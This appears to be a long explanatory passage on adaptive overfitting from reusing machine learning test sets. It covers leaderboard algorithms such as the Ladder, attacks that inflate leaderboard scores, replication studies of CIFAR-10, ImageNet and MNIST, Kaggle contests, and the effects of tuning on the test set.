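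This calculation covers only one attack, but *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, proves a similar result for any sequence of questions, with extra logarithmic factors. Lyu and Talwar (2024) summarize later work in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*. They report that √k/α² items are enough to answer k adaptive questions to within an error of α, and that at least about √k/α are necessary if the items can vary without limit. When the variety is limited, methods too slow to be practical can do better. For practical methods, *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) shows that n items are not enough to give valid answers to about n² adaptive questions, under a standard assumption about computational hardness.

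Suppose the organisers want to answer a million questions instead of 10,000 without losing accuracy. If the analysts fix all their questions in advance, the test set has to be about a third larger. If the questions are adaptive, it has to be about ten times as large with noisy answers and a hundred times as large with exact ones.

Noise makes small differences between classifiers hard to detect on a benchmark. With 1.5 points of noise on each score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which would hide classifier B's one-point lead over A. In a field that progresses through gains of 1%, the test set would lose much of its usefulness.

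### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt got around this by requiring a leaderboard to be accurate only about the best result so far, which they argued is what matters, rather than about every submission. They define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the displayed score and the true error rate of the best model submitted up to then.

Their algorithm, the Ladder, works with error rates, so lower is better:

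1. Choose a margin, for instance one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, compute its error rate on the hidden test set.
3. If this is lower than the displayed record by more than the margin, display it as the new record, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, display the old record again.

If the record error rate is 30% and a submission's is 29.4%, the entrant sees 30% and cannot tell whether the submission was slightly better than the record or far worse.

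The attacker now has only a handful of informative scores, instead of 1,000, on which to base the majority vote. In a random sequence of 1,000 scores, only about seven or eight are better than all the earlier ones, and fewer still are better by a margin.

The proof of the guarantee for every possible analyst again counts the models that might have been submitted. Each new record lowers the displayed error rate by about the margin η or more, so there can be at most about 1/η records. Everything the leaderboard has displayed can be reconstructed from a list of which submissions set a record and what the records were. That list takes about (1/η)·log(k/η) bits, whereas scoring every submission would take at least k. Applying the union bound to the models this allows gives an error of about √(log(k/η)/(ηn)), plus the margin η itself. Shrinking η increases the first term, so the best choice of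 η balances the two and gives a leaderboard error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

As with the fixed models, k is inside a logarithm, even though submissions here can depend on earlier feedback in any way. The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. For 10,000 items, the count gives an error of up to about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 points for a million. But a majority vote based on a million exact scores would get practically all of the 10,000 coin tosses right.

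For real competitions, Blum and Hardt suggest a version that calculates its margin from the data. It compares each submission with the record item by item, as in the paired comparison of A and B, and updates the record only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. They admit that this is a rule of thumb, because the significance test assumes independence, which adaptive submissions violate.

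The Ladder also assumes that entrants are honest about who they are. If the organisers run a separate Ladder for each team, someone with many accounts gets many separate records to learn from. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt instead propose running one Ladder for each rank on the board, which doesn't require knowing who submitted what.

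### Shaking the ladder

Two years later Hardt found a way to attack the Ladder. The majority vote fails against the Ladder because random guessers soon stop setting records. Attackers can keep setting records if they are already certain of the answers to some easy items. They first get many of these items wrong on purpose, which leaves them room to improve. Then they submit random guesses on the remaining items. If the submission doesn't set a record, they correct a few easy answers and resubmit the same guesses, until it does. They know how much the easy items contributed, so they can subtract that from the displayed record to get the score of the guesses alone.

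Each guesser uses up some of the room, so if the leaderboard is accurate to within α, the attackers can recover about 1/α scores before no room is left. A vote based on that many exact scores is inflated by about √(1/(αn)), so α must be at least that large. Solving α = √(1/(αn)) gives α = n^(−1/3). The Ladder's guarantee is therefore close to the best possible, and the same limit applies to any leaderboard that displays something close to the exact test score whenever it announces a record.

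Hardt's repair, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both to the comparison with the record and to the displayed score. The attackers can still recover about 1/α answers, but the answers are now noisy. An adaptive sequence of k noisy answers causes an error of about k^(1/4)/√n, which is the square-root-of-k rule solved for the error instead of the test size. Setting this error equal to α and k equal to 1/α gives α = n^(−2/5), again leaving out logarithms. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes about 5.7 times as many test items with the Shaky Ladder, compared with 8 times as many with the original Ladder and 4 times as many for models fixed in advance.

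In simulations of the ordinary majority vote, adding noise of about three times the chance variation in a score removed most of the inflation. This is less noise than the theorem requires. Hardt conjectured that leaderboards might eventually match the rate for fixed models. He also showed that this would be hard to prove, because any leaderboard that beats n^(−0.4) would also improve on the best known method for answering adaptive questions in general.

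### Worst cases and ordinary researchers

All these results describe how much damage the worst possible sequence of submissions could do. They don't predict how researchers behave. The random guesser is an extreme case because the labels contain nothing to learn, so every gain on the test set is spurious. A researcher who tries a new design usually has some reason to expect it to work on other data too, and may be right.

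A real contest can show far less overfitting than a deliberate attack could produce. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, in which 200 teams had made 1,785 usable submissions to a public leaderboard based on 3,600 items. On a yes-or-no task of that size, one attacker with that many submissions could reach 71% by guessing. In the contest, the leading entries did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, the opposite of overfitting, and Blum and Hardt attributed the difference to chance. Replacing Kaggle's scoring with the Ladder swapped only a few places in the top ten. This was a single contest, though, and Dwork and colleagues' analyst got from 50% to 63% without trying to game the test.

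Blum and Hardt suggest why reuse may often be harmless. If researchers use the test set only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best, and ignore smaller differences, they are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can weaken when a benchmark ranks models by several criteria, but they leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. That depends on what researchers did with the scores they saw, so theory alone is not enough to answer it. One way to find out is to collect new test items from the same source and score the old models again, as researchers later did for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

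## Did years of reuse overfit CIFAR-10 and ImageNet?

By 2018, researchers had been choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for almost a decade. If the theory's worst cases held in practice, much of the reported progress should have existed only on those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) by assembling a new test set the way the original makers had and running 30 published models on it. Their *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the CIFAR-10 study and added ImageNet, with more than 60 models. Every model scored lower on the new images, often much lower, but the order of the models barely changed.

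### How they rebuilt the test sets

The photographs in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures found by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues looked up each CIFAR-10 image there to find the noun that had produced it. The most common noun in the aeroplane class was "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of airliners would not have matched the original. They took the 25 most common nouns in each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and collected new pictures in the same proportions.

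CIFAR-10's makers paid students to pick suitable pictures, then checked the students' choices. For the new set, one author chose the pictures and another checked the choices, both following the original instructions. They removed near-copies of old images and ran no classifier on the new set until it was complete, so their choices could not depend on how well models classified the pictures. The finished set had about 2,000 images.

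For ImageNet, they searched Flickr again and kept to pictures from about the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks, looked at grids of 48 pictures and marked those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who marked it is called its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the original validation images, which most papers had used as their test set, so that the researchers could measure their selection frequencies too. They then sampled ten new pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, matching the spread of selection frequencies among the original images.

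### Three possible causes of a drop

Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's old and new accuracy into three gaps:

- The adaptivity gap is the model's accuracy on the old test images minus its accuracy on an unlimited supply of images of the old kind. This is adaptive overfitting.
- The distribution gap is its accuracy on unlimited images of the old kind minus its accuracy on unlimited images of the new kind. It is positive if the rebuilding process produced harder images.
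- The generalisation gap is its accuracy on unlimited images of the new kind minus its accuracy on the new test images. This is the luck of the draw.

The gaps add up to exactly the drop in score. The third gap is small because nobody used the new images to choose the models. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is at most one percentage point.

Nobody can measure the other two gaps separately for a single model, because both depend on its accuracy on unlimited images of the old kind. But the two gaps should behave differently across a series of models. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if adaptive overfitting were the main problem, their accuracy should have dropped the most on the new images. Scores on the new images would level off while scores on the old ones kept rising.

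### What happened to the scores

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new images for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on those for ImageNet. The best ImageNet model, from 2018, included the official label among its five guesses for 96% of the original images and 90% of the new ones. The winners of the ImageNet contest had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so by this measure the drop equalled about five years of progress.

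The new scores did not level off, however. On a graph of new accuracy against old, the models lay close to a straight line:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points
- ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope is the number of points a model gains on the new test for each extra point on the old one. ResNet-110, a widely used neural network, scored 93.5% on the old CIFAR-10 test and 85.2% on the new one. The best model in the study, a network trained on automatically altered copies of the images, scored 98.4% and 95.5%. Its lead over ResNet-110 grew from 4.9 points to 10.3. If half of the original lead had come from fitting the old test images, and the two tests had been equally hard, the lead would have shrunk to about 2.5 points.

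The comparison changes if we look at relative increases in error. The best model's error rate went from 1.6% to 4.5%, nearly three times as high, while ResNet-110's went from 6.5% to 14.8%, a little over twice as high. The newer model can be said to have held up better, because its error rose by fewer percentage points, or worse, because its error rose by a larger factor, so the slope should be interpreted with care.

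Recht and colleagues sketch a model that helps here. Suppose that every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and that the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. If the difficulties are normally distributed, one can convert each classifier's accuracy with the inverse of Φ, and the old and new results will then lie on a straight line. If the new images are harder but equally varied, every classifier moves down this scale by the same amount. They offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but on this scale a line did fit their results better than it did on plain percentages. Converting some of the published scores gives the last column of this table:

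| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the normal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
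| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

On CIFAR-10, the three models moved down by nearly the same amount, although they came from very different stages of the field. A uniform shift of 0.45 would turn the old scores of ResNet-110 and the best model into 85.6% and 95.5%, almost exactly what happened. The steep slope is therefore roughly what a harder test would produce without any overfitting, because models near 100% have little room to differ on an easy test. This leaves very little room for overfitting that grew with the years of tuning, though it does not mean that the newer models were even better than people had thought.

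The ImageNet figures leave slightly more unexplained. If the best model had shifted only as far as AlexNet did, it would have scored 73.7% instead of 72.2%. Adaptive overfitting might explain those 1.5 points, but so might a new test set whose images vary a little more in difficulty.

This comparison cannot detect overfitting that inflated the scores of early and late models about equally. Such overfitting would lower scores on the new test but leave the ranking unchanged, which is the pattern the new test showed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out probably requires new test images drawn from exactly the same source as the old ones.

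### Were the new ImageNet images harder?

Recht and colleagues suspected from the start that the choice of images affected accuracy. They made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, favouring pictures that more workers had marked as matching their label. All three new sets contained correctly labelled images, and each had an average selection frequency (the share of workers who marked an image as matching its label) at least as high as the original's.

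| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers marked the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-marked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice between these rules changed the average score by 14 points, about the whole range of accuracy among the neural networks that came after AlexNet. It is strange, though, that the matched set was so much harder, since workers had marked the original images only 71% of the time.

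Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was biased. In their analogy, one pile contains coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks out the few fair coins that came up heads each time. These coins' results match the first pile's, but in the next ten flips they will land heads about half the time.

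The new images had the same problem. With only about ten workers per picture, the measured selection frequency is noisy. ImageNet's pictures had already been filtered for quality, while the Flickr pool contained many doubtful ones. A Flickr picture selected by eight of ten workers was therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same score. Matching Flickr pictures to ImageNet pictures on measured frequency produced a new set with lower true frequencies than ImageNet's.

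Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to new workers, 40 per picture, in mixed grids. The workers marked the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, whereas in the first study the new images had scored two points higher. Both figures were higher than in the first study, probably because the requirements for workers were stricter. This should not have affected the comparison, since the workers could not tell which set a picture came from. The first study's own data were consistent with this result. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, which makes the measurements noisier, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

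They then estimated how the models would have done on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 workers are still a sample, so some of the bias remained. A standard correction, which estimates the bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The corrected slope was 1.01 ± 0.09, compared with 1.13 ± 0.05 before correction.

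This correction makes ImageNet models look much less fragile, since about 70% of the drop came from pictures that people, too, were less ready to accept as examples of the class. It also removes the basis for claiming that a point gained on ImageNet is worth more than a point elsewhere. The conclusion about overfitting mostly survives, because a slope of one still means that later models kept their gains in full. Unless the new images were easier in some other respect, overfitting that affects all models equally can account for at most the remaining 3.6 points, or about 5 at the upper end of the margin of error.

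Part of that remainder probably has other causes. Engstrom and colleagues did not model differences in how readily workers mark pictures. They also point out that the old images had satisfied two groups of workers, while the new images had satisfied only one. The two groups worked years apart and may have had different standards.

Their correction applies only to ImageNet. The new CIFAR-10 set had no selection frequencies to remeasure, because two people had chosen its images by eye. In a small test by Recht and colleagues, people did about equally well on the hardest old and new CIFAR-10 images, so whatever made the new images harder for classifiers did not much affect people.

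### The lost MNIST digits

The makers of MNIST, the benchmark of handwritten digits, prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, perhaps because computers were slow in 1994. The other 50,000, which came from the same source, went missing. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recreated them from the original NIST scans.

The makers' published description of how they processed the scans was two paragraphs long and contained errors. Yadav and Bottou wrote a program that followed it, then repeatedly compared the output with the 60,000 known training digits and adjusted the program. They were eventually able to match every training digit to its scan, with only slight differences in the shades of grey. A neural network had an error rate of 0.81% on their version of the 10,000 official test digits and 0.82% on the originals, so the reconstruction was good enough for the purpose.

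On the 50,000 recovered digits, every method they tried did slightly worse:

| Method | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the lost 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

The ranking was almost the same on both sets, and the model with the fewest errors on the official digits also had the fewest on the lost ones. Yadav and Bottou conclude that "test set rot" is real but much less severe than people had feared, and they attribute the stable ranking to comparing classifiers on the same items.

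Even the small increase in errors may not be overfitting. Most of the differences lie within the margin of error for 10,000 digits. They all point the same way, but that would also happen if the official test digits happened to be easy. Almost half of those digits came from 48 Census Bureau employees with very clean handwriting. The nearest-neighbours method, which labels a digit by a vote among the three most similar training digits and has very little to tune, also did worse on the lost digits.

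### What 120 Kaggle contests show

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are all image benchmarks, and most of the models in these studies were neural networks of similar design. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. The data and methods in these contests are far more varied.

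Kaggle normally splits the public and private parts of a test set at random, and entrants see their private scores only at the end. A random split leaves no distribution gap between the two parts, so a public score that exceeds the private one by more than chance would produce is a direct sign of adaptive overfitting. Comparing the two scores would reveal even the uniform overfitting that the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet sets could not rule out.

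Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together and stayed nearly equal. The largest contest, on predicting voting outcomes, drew more than 35,000 submissions, and its public and private scores did not visibly diverge.

The best submissions are the most likely to have adapted to the public score, so the researchers looked separately at the top tenth in each contest. The public scores of these entries were about one point too high in a contest run by the insurer Allstate, but too low in a speech recognition contest of similar size.

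They then calculated, for each submission in the four largest contests, how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one observed. In most of these contests, surprisingly large gaps were more common than chance would explain. They were most common among the top tenth and least common among each team's first submission, as one would expect from overfitting. But in a test set of 200,000 items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The calculation also treats submissions as independent, although many entrants use the same software and make the same mistakes. There was probably some overfitting, but it usually inflated scores by less than one point.

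Five of the 34 contests showed larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues trace each to a fault in the test set:

- In a contest on recognising the surface under a robot, the split was not properly random.
- In a contest on brain recordings, the roughly 4,000 test examples came from only seven people.
- One contest had a public test set of 90 examples.
- Two had private test sets of 209 and 100 examples.

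They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. They also conclude that differences between data sets may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

Kaggle entrants know that the private score decides the prize, so they have a reason not to trust small gains on the public leaderboard. Academic researchers using ImageNet, by contrast, get credit for the public score and are never judged on a private one. The Kaggle contests show that heavy reuse need not cause much overfitting, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when nobody expects a final check.

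Overfitting can also occur when a program chooses the settings of a learning method. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automatic searches for the best settings and finds that about 40% of them ended with settings that did worse on new data than ones the search had already found. The good record of the large contests therefore does not carry over to every use of a held-out score.

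### Would another data set have picked the same winners?

The rebuilt ImageNet test set was designed to resemble the old one as closely as possible. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) instead built a data set as unlike ImageNet as possible, keeping only its scale of 1,000 classes with about 1,000 training images each.

Salaudeen and Hardt chose 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet classes, such as "cleats" and "batter". They took the pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. For each noun, a program picked the pictures whose captions were closest in meaning to the noun's dictionary definition. No one checked the labels, so many are wrong. A classifier they trained to tell these pictures from ImageNet's got 97% of images right.

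A model trained on ImageNet's classes cannot name ImageNot's, so the researchers compared network designs instead of already trained models. They took nine designs, from AlexNet in 2012 to recent ones, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. They knew which ranking they might hope for, and could have produced it by repeatedly adjusting models that disappointed them. To prevent this, they fixed in advance which settings they could adjust and gave every design the same number of attempts.

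The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were much lower, from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for the best design, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But their gains relative to AlexNet were almost identical. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

Moritz Hardt, who also worked on the Kaggle study, concludes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that accuracy figures do not replicate from one data set to another, even when the two are similar, but that rankings do to a surprising degree. He therefore calls rankings, not scores, "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". The evidence for image classification supports him. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MNIST and ImageNot, someone who chose a model by its old ranking would have chosen well,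 but would have expected too much if they had relied on its old accuracy figure. Hardt does not extend the claim to language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks.

ImageNot is less conclusive about what would have happened without ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that a field built around ImageNot could have made the same improvements, but all nine designs they tested had already succeeded on ImageNet. A design that did poorly on ImageNet but would have done well on ImageNot would probably not have been published, so it would not have been among the nine. The experiment shows that the nine designs also work well on other images, but it can't show whether ImageNet led researchers to reject good designs.

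### Where the rankings are less reliable

Rankings hold best when the models are far apart in accuracy. In the study by Recht and colleagues, the top ImageNet model fell to third place on the new images and the fourth rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on those images to the nearest tenth. Small differences can also hide real improvements. On the old CIFAR-10 test, a training technique called Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, added only 0.12 points to one network's accuracy. On the new test it added about 1.5. Researchers who judged Cutout by the 0.12-point gain alone might have dropped it.

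A stable ranking also doesn't guarantee that the score measures the right thing. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label. For a photo of a dog sitting in a street, a model could guess two breeds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, all reasonable answers, and still be marked wrong. Rankings stay largely the same under different scoring rules, but a flaw that affects all models alike would not change the rankings.

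ImageNet's pictures are also unusually easy examples of their classes. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) recreated ImageNet by searching web captions without looking at the pictures, and found that ImageNet models did significantly worse on the new dataset. They attribute the drop to how ImageNet was originally built, because people who select pictures by looking at them tend to keep the stereotypical ones.

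The most serious doubts about the rankings come from images collected for practical purposes. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tests models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six such data sets, including satellite pictures and photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. On several of these, the models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* compares nearly 100 models on photographs of household objects from around the world. Progress on ImageNet improved results on standard robustness tests, which mostly use artificially altered images, by up to 2.5 times as much as it improved results on the household photographs.

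## Why was the overfitting so small, and will that last?

With 1,000 sets of random guesses, an attacker can add ten points to a score on 10,000 yes-or-no items. Researchers have probably tested thousands of models on the ImageNet validation images, yet overfitting added at most a few points to their scores. Computer scientists have proposed several explanations, which could all be true at once. Some involve properties of the test that would limit overfitting by anyone, including an attacker. Others involve how people have built and chosen their models, so overfitting could grow if those practices change.

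### Models make the same mistakes

Image classifiers tend to fail on the same pictures. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models, counting two as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. On average, two models agreed on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes would have agreed on 62%. All 66 models were right on the same 28% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on about 5%.

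Similarity between models limits overfitting because a new model can only be luckier than an old one on images where the two differ. If two equally good models agree on a share s of n images, chance alone makes their scores differ by about √((1 − s)/n). On 50,000 images, that is 0.28 percentage points at 62% agreement and 0.17 at 85%. A researcher who picks the higher-scoring model therefore gains less from luck when the models agree more.

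The union bound ignores this overlap and counts every model as a separate risk, even though a thousand identical models carry only the risk of one. Under this bound, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images can test about 257,000 models fixed in advance before the chance that any score is off by more than one point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the 85% agreement raises this to about a million. Mania and colleagues get 100 million by also assuming that every model is right on a set of easy images and that mistakes on the rest are unrelated. Real models also share mistakes on the hard images, so the true number may be higher.

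Automatic searches produce even more similar models. Mania and colleagues ran a program that searches for good network designs on CIFAR-10, using earlier results to decide what to try next. Its 20 highest-scoring designs averaged 96.9% accuracy and agreed with one another on 97.6% of the images. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 94%. For models this similar, the allowed number of models rises about twelvefold.

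These figures apply only to models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove a bound for researchers who adjust their models in response to earlier scores, but it improves on the usual bound only if all the models those researchers might have submitted, had the scores been different, fall into a limited number of groups of similar models. Nobody can observe those models. Mania and colleagues do not know why the classifiers are so similar, or whether models for tasks other than image classification are as similar.

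### A wrong guess reveals little when there are many classes

The majority-vote attack depends on reversing bad guesses, which only works with two possible answers. On a test with 1,000 classes, an attacker who learns that a guess was wrong still has 999 answers to choose from. Random guesses also vary less in score with more classes, so the attacker has smaller chance gains to combine. On 10,000 items, their standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points with two classes, 0.3 with ten and 0.03 with 1,000.

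Feldman and colleagues proved that after k submissions on a test with n items and m classes, the worst possible inflation of the score is, ignoring logarithmic factors, of order √(k/(mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger. When the first term is larger, an attacker needs about m times as many submissions as on a yes-or-no test to get the same inflation. Their own efficient attack needed even more submissions, growing with the square of m, and they left open whether a better efficient attack existed.

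*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) gives an attack that matches the bound. With a single submission, the attacker labels every image as class 1, keeps that answer if the score is at least 1/m, and otherwise switches every label to class 2. This gains a little because a test set rarely contains exactly equal numbers of each class. With more submissions, the attacker divides the images into groups and does much the same in each. The attacker can write all the submissions in advance and needs the scores only for the final answer.

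Having more classes stops lowering the worst case once k passes about n/m, because k/n is then the larger term. This happens after about 1,000 submissions for CIFAR-10 and about 50 for the ImageNet validation images. The worst case is still milder than the √(k/n) of a yes-or-no test of the same size. For ImageNet after 5,000 submissions, it is about a third as large.

A good model weakens this protection. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet using a network that was right on 75.1% of the images and had the correct label among its top two guesses on 85.3%. When they used the network's confidence in each label as a starting point, 5,200 submissions raised the score by 0.42 points. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident raised it by 1.44 points. When they also restricted each answer to the network's top two guesses, the gain was 3.0 points. The last step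 turned a test with 1,000 classes into something close to a yes-or-no test, so the protection depends on how many answers still seem plausible. Feldman and colleagues think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to do all this by accident.

### Researchers ignore small gains and forget old scores

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers run the Ladder by hand, responding only to clear new records. That depends on how researchers behave, which Blum and Hardt did not observe. The speech researchers who tested themselves every hour kept any change that raised the score, although they were using development data. Someone who did the same on a test set would not be following the Ladder.

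A related idea is that people use old results less and less. Zrnic and Hardt, in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), describe an analyst whose knowledge changes with each new result according to fixed rules, and they limit how strongly past results can influence the next question. Depending on the limit, their bounds range from those for models fixed in advance to those for a fully adaptive analyst. Such an analyst could not make full use of the results of all 1,000 submissions at the end, as the majority vote requires. The description also covers gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks by many small corrections, and may explain why it overfits less than its adaptive nature suggests. The description is plausible for human researchers, but it is again an assumption.

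### Tuning on the test set

Textbooks forbid choosing a model's settings by its test score, but many researchers do it, partly because the official test labels are often secret and a public validation set serves as the test set instead. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, checks a network on the validation images throughout training and keeps the version that scored best. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured how much this practice inflates scores.

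They used five benchmarks. Two were image-style tasks: CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a small variant of MNIST that turns digits into one-dimensional signals. The other three were language tasks: whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For each benchmark they took eight network designs and did the following 30 times per design:

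1. They drew a new random training set and split the leftover examples equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. They picked 30 random configurations, each a combination of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large the training corrections are, and the random seed.
3. They trained one model with each configuration and scored it on both sets.
4. They chose the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compared the two on the test set.

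This took 36,000 trained models. The difference in step 4 can never be negative, because the second model has the best test score by definition. So it is unsurprising that the overfitting was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, and its size is more informative than its significance.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Runs with no gain | Average gain from tuning on the test set | Changes in ranking |
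|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48% | 0.12 points | none |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 41% | 1.1 points | none |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 20% | 0.6 points | one neighbouring pair |
| MRPC | 750 | 13% | 1.3 points | one neighbouring pair |
| RTE | 509 | 26% | 1.8 points | none |

In nearly all the runs with no gain, selecting on the validation set and selecting on the test set led to the same model. Fregonara and colleagues also compared the average gain with the variation in a design's accuracy from run to run. The gain was smaller than one standard deviation of this variation in 20 of 24 cases on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC, and in 15 of 16 cases on the other two tasks.

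The gains were largest on the smallest test sets. MNIST-1D and MRPC have test sets of about the same size, and their gains were about the same too, even though MNIST-1D has ten classes and MRPC has two. This suggests that test set size mattered more than the number of classes, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

They also ran the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. Models tuned on the test set scored 86.12% and models tuned on the validation set scored 86.16%, so the 0.12-point gain did not carry over to the new images.

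The gain was also smaller than luck alone could have produced. If 30 models had all had a true accuracy of about 94% and had made unrelated mistakes, the luckiest would have scored about 0.46 points too high on 11,040 images. The actual gain was a quarter of that. Some configurations really were better than others and won on both sets, and the models probably shared many mistakes, as Mania and colleagues found in their own search.

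Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they say so. Their rankings support this only if everyone tunes on the test set. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa came first with 86.2% and RoBERTa second with 86.0% after tuning on the validation set. If only RoBERTa's developers had tuned on the test set, it would have scored 87.1% and taken first place. Run-to-run variation is also a lenient standard for judging the gain from tuning on the test set, because it includes the effect of drawing new data for each run, much of which cancels out when everyone uses the same test images. A gain of 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 is as large as the one Cutout showed on the old test images, so it could decide whether a new technique looks useful.

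The main limitation is that the search adapted very little. Random search ignores the scores until the final choice, so it resembles testing models fixed in advance, for which the theory never predicted much overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a search guided by earlier results could overfit more. They also point out that 30 configurations is a small budget and that they measured one search at a time, while a public benchmark accumulates the choices of a whole field.

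They did repeat the experiment for one MNIST-1D network with 100 configurations. Selecting on the validation set and selecting on the test set gave the same model in 16 of 30 runs, about as often as before. But they also enlarged both sets to 10,000 examples each, which makes agreement more likely, so the repeat cannot show the effect of the larger budget alone.

### Many ways to be best

The Ladder works because a single ranking produces few new records. Allouah and Duchi studied what happens when users can rank models by several criteria and weight them as they choose.

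Suppose a benchmark measures errors in mathematics and in translation, and three models arrive in this order:

| Model | Errors in mathematics | Errors in translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If the leaderboard shows only the best average, the second model sets a record and the third does not, so the third model's developers learn almost nothing about its score. But a user who cares only about translation will rank the third model first, by 30 points. To serve this user, the leaderboard has to publish the third model's score, including any part due to luck on these test items. The model's developers can then use that information in their next submission.

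The Ladder limits the number of records on a single criterion by requiring each new record to beat the last by a set margin. If models are judged on several criteria, the number that can each become best by a fixed margin, under some weighting of those criteria, can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

The theorem concerns how many test items a leaderboard needs to show the best score so far, to within a fixed error, for every possible weighting of the criteria. With k submissions and a fixed number of criteria, the test set only has to grow with log k, as it does under the Ladder. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log k, the test set has to grow with √k, as it would if the leaderboard had to score every adaptive submission accurately. That threshold is low because log k grows so slowly. Going from a thousand submissions to a million only doubles it.

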